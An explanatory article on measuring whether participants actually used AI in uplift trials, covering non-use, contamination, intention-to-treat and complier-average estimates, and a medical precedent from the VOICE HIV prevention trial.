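# Measuring whether participants actually used AI assistance in uplift trials

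## Access to AI and use of AI in an uplift trial

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to an AI arm, which gets the AI, or a control arm, which does not, and compare how well the two arms do. Because the assignment is random, the arms should be alike on average in skill, patience and anything else that affects performance, so researchers can attribute a difference larger than chance would produce to the AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the name a misnomer because not every such trial finds that AI raises performance.

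Researchers have used uplift trials to study programmers, lawyers, customer-service staff and students. AI developers and governments also use them to study misuse, such as whether a chatbot could bring someone with little training closer to making a biological weapon. The British government's AI Safety Institute defined uplift studies in terms of this kind of misuse, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers in these trials work on a harmless task that calls for similar skills, such as growing cells or assembling a benign virus.

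Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers on its own, are cheaper than uplift trials, but they don't test how people use the model. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often outscored novices with access to the same models, so a model's own score is a poor guide to what a person can do with it. Models are also getting close to full marks on many existing benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, gives this as one reason why trials with people matter more than they used to.

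The results of uplift trials inform decisions about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's own trials, which showed that AI notably helped participants plan how to acquire a bioweapon, contributed to the stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

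Misuse trials usually compare people who have the internet and AI with people who have only the internet. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) gave one group ChatGPT o1 and the internet and the other group only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which used the same design with 153 novices and the leading models of three companies. Both groups get the internet because a would-be attacker already has it, and the trial is meant to measure what AI adds. People in the AI group can therefore do the whole task with search engines, textbooks and video tutorials, without ever opening the chatbot.

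### Four things a trial can record

A phrase like "the AI group" suggests a group of people who used AI. Strictly, it refers to people whom a random draw placed in the AI arm. Whether they used anything is a separate fact, and a trial can record up to four such facts about each participant:

- assignment, the arm in which the draw placed the participant;
- access, whether the participant could in practice open and run the AI;
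- any use, whether the participant ever put a question to it;
- amount or quality of use, how much the participant asked and how well.

In a hypothetical trial, novices spend two weeks learning to keep a cell culture alive. The AI arm has study laptops with a chatbot, the control arm has the same laptops without it, and both arms can use the web.

Marta is assigned to the AI arm but has no access for most of the trial, because her account locks on the first morning and nobody fixes it until the last day. Tomasz, also in the AI arm, has access, but he likes to learn from videos and never opens the chatbot. Ines barely uses it. She asks one question on the first day, gets a reply that contradicts the label on the bottle, and goes back to searching the web. Oskar uses the chatbot heavily but poorly. He sends four hundred prompts without learning that he could upload a photograph of his cells,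 describes them badly in words, and copies out whatever comes back. Priya is in the control arm, but in the evenings she asks the chatbot on her own phone what went wrong that day.

If the researchers record only assignment, they will count four people with AI and one without, even though just three of the five (Ines, Oskar and Priya) used it.

Real participants' use of AI varies as widely. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, each person's total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes), and 40 per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image. All of these participants had received the same four hours of training in using such models.

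### Non-use, contamination and the four types of participant

Tomasz is a case of non-use, in which a participant in the AI arm does not use the AI. Priya is a case of contamination, in which a participant in the control arm uses AI. Both are failures of adherence, the degree to which participants do what their arm prescribes. Both make the arms more alike than the design intended. If AI helps, Tomasz misses the benefit and Priya gets it, so the measured difference between the arms shrinks.

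Ines's case shows that researchers need a threshold for non-use. She used the AI if the rule is "at least one prompt", but not under a stricter rule such as the one Kelly and colleagues suggest as an example, in which a participant complies by using the assigned tool on more than 80 per cent of tasks. Either rule is defensible, but the researchers have to choose before they see the results, or they can pick the one that suits them. Marta should be treated separately from Tomasz, although both have empty logs. He preferred not to use the AI, while she was prevented by an equipment fault that a real attacker would have had fixed within the hour.

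Statisticians sort participants into four types by whether they would use AI if assigned to the AI arm and whether they would use it if assigned to the control arm.

| | Would use AI in the control arm | Would not use AI in the control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Would use AI in the AI arm | Always-user | Complier |
| Would not use AI in the AI arm | Defier | Never-user |

A complier uses AI if assigned to the AI arm and does not if assigned to the control arm. In a trial with perfect adherence, every participant would be a complier. Tomasz is probably a never-user. Priya is probably an always-user, since someone who breaks a rule to use a chatbot would be unlikely to ignore one she was allowed to use. Defiers, who do the opposite of what they are assigned, are possible, though analysts usually assume that there are none. For example, a participant who dislikes having her conversations recorded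 might avoid the study's chatbot in the AI arm but secretly use her own in the control arm.

Each participant is in only one arm, so researchers can see whether they use AI in that arm but not whether they would have used it in the other. Someone who uses AI in the AI arm may be a complier or an always-user, and someone who doesn't use it in the control arm may be a complier or a never-user. Researchers therefore can't identify which participants are compliers. However, random assignment lets them estimate how common each type is if they assume there are no defiers, and the formulas for the effect of using AI rely on these estimates.

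A participant's type can change from one trial to another, because it depends on the trial's rules and its definition of use. Priya would be a complier in a supervised three-hour session with no phone and no homework. Tomasz might become one too if he had a better introduction to the chatbot.

### Why contamination is easier than in a drug trial

The terms come largely from medicine and economics, and medical trials have long had participants who do not take their pills. But control groups in those trials seldom have much chance to take the treatment, because a patient who does not receive an experimental drug from the investigators probably cannot find it elsewhere. In an uplift trial, the withheld treatment is AI, which control participants can use on their phones, often for free. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues drew the same contrast.

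Several other things make control participants more likely to use AI against the rules. In a drug trial, the control group often takes a placebo and doesn't know it isn't getting the drug. There is no placebo for a chatbot, so people in the control arm of an uplift trial know they are working without one. McCaslin and colleagues recommend bonuses for good performance, because real attackers would be highly motivated, but they also warn that bonuses give participants a motive to break the rules. Long trials also give participants many evenings at home when they could ask a chatbot a question or two.

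Some contamination is unintentional. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, and a participant may read one before realizing what it is. Developers who want a control arm free of AI therefore sometimes try to recreate the web of 2023, which is getting harder as AI-written text spreads across ordinary pages. Spillover can also occur when a control participant who never uses the AI picks up its advice from a friend in the other arm.

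Researchers try to prevent unauthorized AI use with blocks and rules. Hong and colleagues kept the arms in separate rooms, supplied the devices, blocked every AI tool they knew of (including search summaries) on both the devices and the network, and forbade study at home. Still, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm said in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI for the study. That is low for an eight-week trial, but it includes only those who admitted it. Zhang and colleagues logged every call to the models on their own platform and say they cannot rule out use elsewhere. They are somewhat reassured that most of the participants on their written tasks were hourly staff working on site, with no bonus to gain from cheating.

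### The kinds of record

Six kinds of record can show whether people used AI. The list starts with those tied most closely to the study's own chatbot.

- A chat export, the saved text of a participant's conversations, contains every question and answer on the study account and nothing from any other account.
- A token count gives the volume of text that passed between the participant and the model, but a thoughtful question and a pasted manual differ in it only by length.
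- A browser and network log lists the sites and programs that a participant opened on study equipment, and for how long, but usually not what the participant typed there, and it has no trace of a phone on mobile data.
- A screen recording shows what the participant read, copied or scrolled past, including AI summaries in search results, but it takes hours to review and stops at the edge of the screen.
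- A proctor, a person who supervises the session, can spot a phone under the desk but cannot follow every screen at once or go home with the participants.
- A survey can cover use on any device at any hour, but only as far as participants remember it and are willing to admit it.

The last weakness of surveys is that they can make a heavy user of AI look like a light one, even in the AI arm, where use is allowed. Kelly and colleagues note that people may understate their use for fear of seeming dependent on AI.

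These records are much better at detecting non-use in the AI arm than contamination, meaning AI use in the control arm. The AI arm's permitted chatbot runs on an account that the researchers control, so an empty chat export is good evidence that the participant never asked that chatbot anything. In the control arm, an empty log shows only that the participant did not use AI on the equipment that produced the log. To detect use elsewhere, researchers depend on proctors and participants' honesty. They can therefore report the number of tokens used in the AI arm and still have only a rough idea of how much AI the control arm used.

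### Two readings of a null result

Suppose two trials of the same model both find no detectable difference between the arms, and only the usage logs reveal how the trials differ. In the first, nearly everyone in the AI arm used the chatbot every day. In the second, one person in eight did, and the rest relied on web searches. The first result is evidence that the model does not help novices much with this task, as novices currently use it. The second provides very little evidence about the model. It may still show what happens when an employer provides a tool that few people want, but a developer deciding on safeguards has to consider a motivated attacker, who would use the chatbot.

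In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, against five of the 76 in the control arm. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI arm averaged 23 logged prompts a day, so a general failure to use the AI is unlikely to explain the result. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND reviewed the saved conversations and found, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, that the models often gave incorrect advice, which completion rates alone could not have revealed.

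## Estimating the effect of access and the effect of use

Researchers who know which participants used the AI can either compare the trial arms as randomly assigned or compare the people who used AI with the people who didn't. The two estimates can differ by a factor of two or more on the same data. Comparing users with non-users is usually the least trustworthy approach, though it is the obvious one.

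In a hypothetical trial, 200 novices attempt a laboratory task, 100 in each arm, and each either succeeds or fails. Both arms contain the same mix of people, and nobody is a defier.

| Type | Number in each arm | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-users | 10 | unknown | 50% |
| Never-users | 30 | 10% | unknown |
| Compliers | 60 | 20% | 35% |

The researchers can't see this table, because they don't know anyone's type. If their records are perfect, they see the following.

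| | Users | Non-users | Whole arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 26 of 70 succeed | 3 of 30 succeed | 29 of 100 succeed |
| Control arm | 5 of 10 succeed | 15 of 90 succeed | 20 of 100 succeed |

### Four estimates from the same data

The intention-to-treat effect (ITT) is the difference in success rates between the arms as assigned. Here it is 29 minus 20, or 9 percentage points. Participants count in their assigned arm even if they ignored the chatbot in the AI arm or used one in the control arm, so the ITT measures the effect of offering access under the conditions of the trial.

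An as-treated analysis ignores assignment and compares users with non-users. Across the two arms, 31 of the 80 users succeed (38.75 per cent), compared with 18 of the 120 non-users (15 per cent). The as-treated estimate is therefore 23.75 percentage points.

A per-protocol analysis keeps participants in their assigned arms but leaves out everyone who did not adhere to their assignment. The researchers compare the 70 users in the AI arm, of whom 37.1 per cent succeed, with the 90 non-users in the control arm, of whom 16.7 per cent succeed. The difference is 20.5 percentage points.

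The complier-average effect (CACE) is the average effect of use among compliers. The first table shows that it is 15 points, since compliers succeed 35 per cent of the time with AI and 20 per cent without. The researchers can't see that table, but they can reach the same number with a formula:

CACE = ITT ÷ difference in use

The difference in use is the share of participants who used AI in the AI arm minus the share who did in the control arm, here 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Dividing 9 points by 0.60 gives 15 points.

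### Why comparing users with non-users goes wrong

The as-treated and per-protocol estimates are too high because the people who use AI in this trial differ from the people who don't. Without AI, never-users succeed 10 per cent of the time and compliers succeed 20 per cent of the time. Perhaps never-users are less interested in both the task and the chatbot. Always-users do better with AI than compliers do, though nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to skill they would have had without it.

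In the as-treated analysis, a quarter of the users are always-users and half of the non-users are never-users. The difference in outcomes between users and non-users is therefore partly the effect of AI and partly the difference between these kinds of people. The per-protocol analysis has the same problem to a lesser degree. It excludes the control arm's always-users and the AI arm's never-users, but 10 of the remaining 70 users are always-users and 30 of the remaining 90 non-users are never-users.

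The as-treated and per-protocol estimates can also be too low. Suppose the never-users are experienced biologists who see no need for a chatbot, and 60 per cent of them succeed. The ITT is still 9 points and the CACE is still 15, because the biologists do equally well in both arms. But the as-treated estimate falls to −1.25 points, wrongly suggesting that AI did slight harm, and the per-protocol estimate falls to 3.8. So researchers can't treat either estimate as an upper limit on the effect of use.

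Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state the general rule that comparing people by something they do after assignment has no valid causal interpretation unless that behaviour is as good as random, given the treatment and the measured background characteristics. Adjusting for test scores or laboratory experience can therefore help, but only if those measurements capture whatever makes people use AI. Patience and curiosity probably matter too, and few trials measure them. Medical researchers have found that even patients taking a placebo can do better if they take it faithfully than those who don't.

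*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) proposes grouping people by how they would behave under each possible assignment, then comparing treatments within those groups, called principal strata. Always-users, never-users, compliers and defiers are principal strata. Random assignment doesn't change anyone's stratum, so comparing compliers in one arm with compliers in the other is as fair as comparing people of the same age. However, researchers can't identify which participants are compliers.

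### How the complier formula works

The simplest version of the formula comes from research on social programmes. *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* (Bloom, 1984) considers people who are assigned to a programme but never take part. If assignment doesn't affect the no-shows, and nobody in the control group can get into the programme, the whole difference between the groups comes from those who took part. Researchers can then estimate the effect on participants by dividing the ITT by the share of the treatment group that took part. A US Department of Labor paper (2017) calls this the "Bloom method". In an example from EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, 80 per cent of the treatment group comply and the ITT is 40, so the effect on compliers is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

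Uplift trials often have AI users in both arms, and that case needs a more general result. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) proved this result, and *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) set out its assumptions for trials in which some people do not follow their assignment. Economists have since applied the method to coding assistants at work.

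The reasoning is short. Always-users use AI in both arms, so assignment makes no difference to them, and the same goes for never-users, who use it in neither. If there are no defiers, this leaves the compliers:

ITT = (share of always-users × 0) + (share of never-users × 0) + (share of compliers × CACE)

In the AI arm, 70 per cent of participants used AI, and they are the always-users and compliers. The 10 per cent who used it in the control arm are all always-users. The difference, 60 per cent, is the share of compliers, and dividing the ITT by that share gives the CACE.

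Researchers can also work out how often compliers succeed, even though they can't name a single one.

1. All 10 users in the control arm are always-users, and 5 of them succeed. Because assignment is random, the AI arm should also have about 10 always-users and 5 successes among them.
2. The AI arm has 70 users with 26 successes. Taking away the always-users leaves 60 compliers with 21 successes, or 35 per cent.
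3. All 30 non-users in the AI arm are never-users, and 3 of them succeed. The control arm should have about the same.
4. The control arm has 90 non-users with 15 successes. Taking away the never-users leaves 60 compliers with 12 successes, or 20 per cent.

These rates matter when researchers report uplift as a ratio. By assignment, participants in the AI arm succeed 29 ÷ 20 = 1.45 times as often as those in the control arm. Among compliers, the ratio is 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75. A reader who takes 1.45 for the effect of using AI will underestimate that effect. Dividing by the difference in use works only for differences, so researchers need the compliers' own success rates to calculate the 1.75.

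### The assumptions, and how AI trials can break them

The formula gives the complier effect only under four assumptions. Without them, as Angrist, Imbens and Rubin showed, the result is only the ITT effect of assignment on success divided by the ITT effect of assignment on use.

The assumption of random assignment is usually safe when participants are assigned, but it can fail later if people drop out. Suppose the 10 always-users in the control arm quit because they are annoyed at being denied AI. The remaining 90 succeed 16.7 per cent of the time, so the apparent ITT rises from 9 points to 12.3 and the apparent CACE from 15 to 17.6. Researchers can reduce this bias by measuring outcomes for everyone they assigned, including people who have stopped taking the trial seriously.

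The formula also assumes that assignment affects the outcome only through use, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Imbens and Angrist point out that random assignment does not guarantee this. People who know they have AI may try harder or become complacent, and people in the control arm may lose motivation. An introductory class on the chatbot might also teach useful biology. If the class raised the never-users' success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the AI arm would gain 3 successes not caused by AI use. The ITT would be 12 points, which is still the correct effect of the whole package, but the formula would give a CACE of 20 instead of 15.

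In a drug trial, a placebo guards against much of this. In a panel at the University of Pennsylvania's 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials, statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen said that researchers can estimate the complier effect under reasonable assumptions when the control arm has no access to the treatment and the trial is double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor investigators know who received the treatment. An uplift trial can come close to denying the control arm access to AI by supervising participants in a room, but it can't be double-blind without a placebo. Researchers can still give both arms the same task instructions, equipment, supervision and general training, so that the arms differ as little as possible apart from access to the AI.

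The third assumption is that there are no defiers. Imbens and Angrist call it "fundamentally untestable" because it concerns what each person would have done in the other arm. De Chaisemartin (2017) notes that if there are defiers, the formula gives a weighted difference between the effects on compliers and on defiers, which can be very misleading. *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) shows that the effects can even cancel out. In an uplift trial, for example, 40 compliers who each gain 15 points from AI would add 6 successes to the AI arm, and 20 defiers who each gain 30 points from AI would add 6 successes to the control arm, where they use it. Both arms would then have the same number of successes, even though AI helped everyone who used it.

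A trial of AI against no AI probably has few defiers, since most people find it easier to use a chatbot when they have permission and an account. The assumption that there are no defiers is much less likely to hold when both arms get AI and researchers want to know whether a new interface helps by making people use AI more. Imbens and Angrist describe a similar case, in which two officials screen applicants for a programme. One official may accept more applicants overall but reject some whom the other would have accepted. Similarly, a voice assistant might attract more users than a text chatbot but put off a few people who prefer to type.

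Finally, one participant's assignment or use must not affect another's result. This assumption, called no interference, can fail if friends in different arms share advice. If advice from the AI arm raised the control compliers' success from 20 to 25 per cent, the control arm would have 23 successes, the ITT would shrink to 6 points and the CACE to 10. Researchers could not detect the problem even from a perfect log of AI use, because the control compliers would not have used a chatbot themselves. Separate rooms help, as does assigning whole classes or teams to an arm, although researchers then need many classes or teams.

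Some failures do show up in the data. When the outcome is success or failure, using AI can't change anyone's chance of success by more than 100 points, so the ITT can't be larger than the difference in use. If the arms differed by 9 points in success and only 5 points in use, the formula would estimate an effect of 180 points, which is impossible. Chance could produce that result in a small trial, but in a large one it would mean that an assumption had failed or that the usage records were badly wrong. *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (2024) discusses what to do when the data reject the assumptions jointly. Researchers can relax one assumption if they have other information about which one probably failed.

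### When the record of use is wrong

The intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate doesn't depend on the usage record, but the complier average causal effect (CACE) estimate does, because the record supplies its denominator.

Suppose the researchers log only the study's own chatbot accounts and miss all ten users in the control arm. They think nobody in the control arm used AI, so they apply Bloom's simple version of the formula and divide by the 70 per cent of the AI arm who used the chatbot. They get 9 ÷ 0.70 = 12.9 points instead of 15. Hidden use in the control arm therefore makes AI look less useful to compliers than it was. Hidden use in the AI arm has the opposite effect. If the researchers knew about all ten control users but missed ten people in the AI arm who used AI on their own phones instead, they would divide by 0.50 and get 18.

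A larger error can come from the definition of use. So far, a user has been anyone who used AI at all. Suppose the researchers set a stricter threshold that excludes people who asked only a few stray questions, and 35 people in the AI arm and 5 in the control arm meet it. The difference in use falls to 0.30, and the formula gives 9 ÷ 0.30 = 30 points. The estimated effect of use has doubled, although the participants' behaviour and results are the same.

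The 30 is not a reliable estimate of the effect of heavy use. The stricter definition counts light users as non-users, but the ITT still includes any successes they owe to AI, and the formula attributes those successes to the heavy users. This violates the assumption that assignment affects the outcome only through "use", because assignment now also affects it through light use.

Angrist and Imbens worked out how large the error is. No use is level 0, light use is level 1 and heavy use is level 2. Assignment to the AI arm moves 60 people in 100 from no use to at least light use, and 30 of those 60 on to heavy use, for a total of 90 steps up per 100 people. Dividing the ITT of 9 points by 0.90 steps per person gives 10 points per step. The strict definition counts only 30 of the 90 steps, so it gives 30 points, three times the effect per step.

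If each step is worth 10 points to everyone, the 30 light-using compliers gain 10 points each (3 successes) and the 30 heavy-using compliers gain 20 points each (6 successes), which together account for the 9 extra successes. The true effect of heavy use compared with none would then be 20 points, and the strict definition overstates it by half. Angrist and Imbens also show that the estimate keeps the right sign under their assumptions, so a bad threshold can greatly exaggerate how much a helpful tool helps but won't make it look harmful.

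The looser definition also has a drawback. The 15 points are an average effect across half light use and half heavy use, so another trial with the same chatbot and keener participants could get a different number. Counting steps doesn't solve this if the steps don't measure anything useful. A token count would put Oskar at the top level for his four hundred clumsy prompts. Researchers who report a CACE should probably use "any use" as the main definition, since it leaves the fewest assisted people among the non-users. They should probably also show the results under stricter definitions beside it, with a warning about the bias from counting assisted people as non-users.

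### Dividing by a small difference in use

The CACE is always at least as large as the ITT, but it does not strengthen the evidence from a disappointing trial, because dividing by the difference in use increases the statistical noise along with the estimate. With 100 people in each arm, the ITT of 9 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from about −3 to 21 points. If the difference in use is taken as exactly 0.60, dividing the ends of the interval by it gives about −5 to 35 points for the CACE. The estimate and its uncertainty have both grown by two thirds, and both intervals include zero.

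Angrist and Imbens give an example from American census data on more than 120,000 men. Because of school-leaving laws, men born in the first quarter of the year had on average 0.18 years less schooling than men born in the fourth quarter, and they earned about 0.9 per cent less a week. Dividing the difference in earnings by the difference in schooling gives a return of 5.3 per cent for each year at school. The division also raises the standard error, a measure of the noise, from about 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points. The effect is about two and a half times its standard error before the division and a little under three times afterwards.

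A small difference in use between the arms does more damage in an uplift trial than in a larger study, because an uplift trial has at most hundreds of participants and its estimates are less precise. If only one person in eight in the AI arm used the chatbot and nobody in the control arm did, an uncertainty of 12 points either way in the intention-to-treat effect (ITT) would become about 95 points either way in the complier average causal effect (CACE). That interval would cover nearly every possible effect on the compliers, harmful or helpful. When the difference in use is so small that it might be zero, the usual formulas for the interval also become unreliable, and researchers need special methods, which can return an interval with no limits.

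If the effect on compliers stays the same and the difference in use between the arms falls by half, the ITT also falls by half, and researchers need about four times as many participants to detect it. Getting more of the AI arm to use the AI, through better training or accounts that work on the first morning, is usually far cheaper than recruiting the extra participants.

### Choosing the estimate before the trial

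From the same results, a developer who wanted to play down the risk could report 9 points and a critic could report 30. Researchers can prevent this by committing in advance to the effect they will estimate, as drug regulators already expect. The International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common technical rules for medicines, adopted guidance on this in E9(R1), its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). The guidance centres on the estimand, an exact description of the effect the researchers want to know. The description must cover intercurrent events, which are things that happen after treatment begins and affect what the outcome means, such as a patient taking a different drug. According to the summary of *E9(R1) statistical principles for clinical trials*, the statistical analysis should then follow from the estimand.

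In an uplift trial, non-use, contamination and locked accounts are all intercurrent events. ECRIN, a European network for clinical research, lists the guidance's five strategies for handling such events. They would handle the case of Priya, the control participant who asked a chatbot for help in the evenings, in quite different ways.

| Strategy | What researchers would do about Priya |
|---|---|
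| Treatment policy | Count her result in the control arm, whatever she did, which leads to the ITT |
| Hypothetical | Estimate how she would have done without the chatbot |
| Composite | Make "without AI" part of the definition of success, so that she counts as a failure |
| While on treatment | Use her results only up to the evening when she first asked the chatbot |
| Principal stratum | Estimate the effect among compliers, who probably don't include her, which leads to the CACE |

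The composite strategy would be a poor choice for most misuse trials, because it would lower the control arm's success rate each time someone in that arm broke the rules, making AI look more dangerous. The hypothetical strategy suits a participant with a locked account better than it suits Priya, because a real attacker would get the account fixed. Even then, the researchers have to guess how the locked-out participant would have done, and they should show how much the result depends on that guess.

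Researchers can't leave the choice until the end, because it also determines what they must record. To report a CACE, they need to record AI use as well in the control arm as in the AI arm. GMP Compliance's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, a summary for the drug industry, says researchers should report the number and timing of intercurrent events in each group. In an uplift trial, that would mean reporting how many people in the control arm used AI and when they started, and how many in the AI arm never used it.

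Statisticians disagree about how far to rely on the less traditional strategies. Fleming (2025) considers it unfortunate that many drug trials have proposed hypothetical, while-on-treatment or principal-stratum strategies for their main results. At the Pennsylvania conference, Devan Mehrotra defended principal strata, which his team had used for the main analysis of an HIV vaccine trial, with the method fixed in advance. The treatment-policy strategy has a practical advantage that is important for AI trials. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025) reports that some statisticians think it can handle events that nobody listed beforehand, whereas researchers must name the events for the other strategies. If a search engine adds an AI assistant halfway through an eight-week trial, the ITT is still clearly the effect of assignment in that setting. For uplift trials, it seems sensible to make the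 ITT the main result and the CACE a planned second one, with the threshold for use written into the protocol.

### Which estimate suits which misuse question

A developer deciding whether to release a model to the public wants to know its effect across a population where some people will use it heavily and others will ignore it. The ITT estimate comes closest to this because it includes everyone given access, however much they chose to use the model, even if they never did. But how well it predicts the effect of a release depends on how closely use in the trial resembles use outside it. Volunteers in a laboratory may use a chatbot less than people who have sought it out, or more if the researchers keep reminding them to.

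The ITT also leaves out whatever the always-users gained from AI, because they had it in both arms. If those in the control arm used the model under test, the ITT understates the effect of releasing that model into a world without it by the amount they gained. In the invented trial, always-users succeed half the time with AI. If none of them would have succeeded without it, release would add another 5 points to the ITT, for a total of 14. If AI made no difference to them, the total would stay at 9. If they instead used another chatbot already on the market, the control arm may be a fair picture of the world without the release, because people will go on using that chatbot whether or not the developer releases the new model.

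A government may instead worry about one determined group that would use the AI for weeks and keep going after bad answers. The CACE doesn't estimate the effect on such a group, although it seems more suitable than the ITT because it concerns people who used the tool. Compliers do without AI when researchers withhold it, whereas a determined attacker would find a way to use it anyway. That makes him an always-user, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) point out that the method is uninformative about always-users and never-users. Half the compliers in the invented trial were also light users, so their level of use doesn't match the group's either.

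Without further assumptions, the trial can't even show what would happen if all its own participants used AI. Nobody observed the never-users with AI or the always-users without it, so their success rates in those conditions could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The average effect of everyone using AI, compared with nobody using it, could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 41 percentage points, before allowing for chance. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* makes a related criticism of effects within principal strata in general, which is that they apply to an unknown subset of the population, and that their role in a decision may be unclear where that subset is small.

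Researchers who want to learn about a determined actor would do better to change the trial's design than the formula used to estimate the effect. They could recruit people who are willing to rely on AI, train them until they use it well, require a minimum amount of use in the AI arm and supervise the control arm closely. If nearly everyone adhered, the ITT and the CACE would be almost equal, and both would estimate the effect of heavy use by motivated people. The result would still apply only to the kind of people who volunteered and to the weeks the trial lasted.

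Researchers cannot determine the most that the tool could do from an average effect. The CACE of 15 points corresponds to 9 extra successes among 60 compliers. Perhaps all 60 had a slightly better chance, or perhaps AI took 9 of them from certain failure to certain success and did nothing for the other 51. The estimate is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a developer worried about the worst case. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outscored their novice users, which suggests that the compliers may also have missed much of what the model knew. To get nearer to the limit, researchers can test the model on its own, pair it with expert prompters, and let them try again when they fail. Even that gives a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

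## A medical precedent: trials in which participants did not take the drug

Medical researchers dealt with non-use long before anyone ran an uplift trial. In a large HIV trial, women reported taking about 90 per cent of their doses, but fewer than a third of their blood samples contained the drug. In an older heart trial, men who took their pills regularly were much less likely to die than men who didn't, even when the pills were placebos.

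### VOICE: a drug that most women did not take

The VOICE trial (Vaginal and Oral Interventions to Control the Epidemic) tested whether women could avoid HIV infection by using an antiretroviral drug every day. In *Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women*, Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe to five groups of about 1,000. Three groups received an active product: tenofovir tablets, tablets combining tenofovir with the drug emtricitabine, or a vaginal gel containing tenofovir. The other two received placebo tablets or placebo gel. Staff tested the women for HIV every month, and 91 per cent of the women stayed to the end.

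To track use during the trial, staff interviewed the women and counted their leftover tablets and gel applicators each month. Every three months, the women also answered questions privately on a computer. Estimated adherence was near 90 per cent with all three methods. After the trial, the researchers tested blood samples from a random selection of women in the active groups for tenofovir.

| | Tenofovir tablets | Combined tablets | Tenofovir gel |
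|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of HIV infection relative to placebo | 1.49 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 0.97 to 2.29 | 0.73 to 1.49 | 0.61 to 1.21 |
| Adherence according to interviews | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Adherence according to returned products | 84% | 88% | 83% |
| Blood samples containing tenofovir | 30% | 29% | 25% |
| Women with no tenofovir in any quarterly sample | 58% | 50% | 57% |

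The first two rows give the intention-to-treat result, excluding the few women who already had HIV when they enrolled. All three intervals include 1, the value for no difference from placebo, so the trial found no evidence that any of the products prevented infection. The blood tests showed that very few women took the drug almost every day, so the trial provides very little evidence about whether it protects women who do. Without those tests, a reader would reasonably have concluded that it does not.

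Non-use could hide much of a drug's protection. If only three women in ten took a drug that cut their risk by 70 per cent, and all ten otherwise faced the same risk, infections in the group would fall by only 21 per cent. The researchers had designed VOICE to detect a reduction of at least 55 per cent.

The blood tests showed that VOICE had barely tested the drug, but they could not show that the drug worked. That evidence came from other trials. In Partners PrEP, which enrolled couples in which one partner had HIV, the combined tablets reduced infections among women by 66 per cent. *Synthesis of protective oral PrEP adherence levels in cisgender women* gives the share of blood samples without detectable drug among people assigned the combined tablets: 19 per cent in Partners PrEP, 71 per cent in VOICE and 64 per cent in FEM-PrEP, another trial among African women that found no protection.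 This comparison is not randomised either, and the women in these trials differed in more than their use of the tablets. It still fits the view that the tablets failed in VOICE mainly because women did not take them.

The null result was still a fair measure of the effect of offering the products, rather than of taking them. Offering them for daily use, with counselling, did not detectably reduce infections among the women in the trial, and a health ministry planning the same programme would need to know that.

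### Why a good measure of use did not rescue the comparison

The blood results let the researchers compare women who had used the drug with women who hadn't. In the gel group, women with tenofovir in their blood at the first quarterly visit later became infected at a rate of 1.9 per 100 a year, compared with 6.1 for those without it. After adjustment for background characteristics, the rate was about two-thirds lower among women with tenofovir in their blood.

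This is an as-treated comparison, and measuring use accurately does not remove its bias. Women with detectable drug were more likely to be over 25, married and mothers of more than one child. Women with these characteristics were less likely to catch HIV even in the placebo groups. Marrazzo and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics, but they could not measure how often each woman encountered the virus, which they call the most important potential confounder. A woman whose only partner did not have HIV would have stayed uninfected with or without the gel. The association was also no longer significant when they related infection to drug detection at every visit instead of the first one.

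### What the women reported, and why

van der Straten, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures*, checked the women's reports against their drug levels. They took one randomly chosen visit for each of 472 women in the active groups and set a very low bar, counting a woman as a non-user only if her drug level suggested no use at all in the past week. By that standard, 69 per cent of the women assigned tablets were non-users. In interviews, 4 per cent said they had taken none.

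The blood test found no sign of the drug in any of the 11 women who told an interviewer that they had taken no tablets that week. It also found none in 67 per cent of the 295 women who said they had taken at least one. The interviews about tablets agreed with the blood test 36 per cent of the time, whereas assuming that nobody was taking the tablets would have been right 69 per cent of the time.

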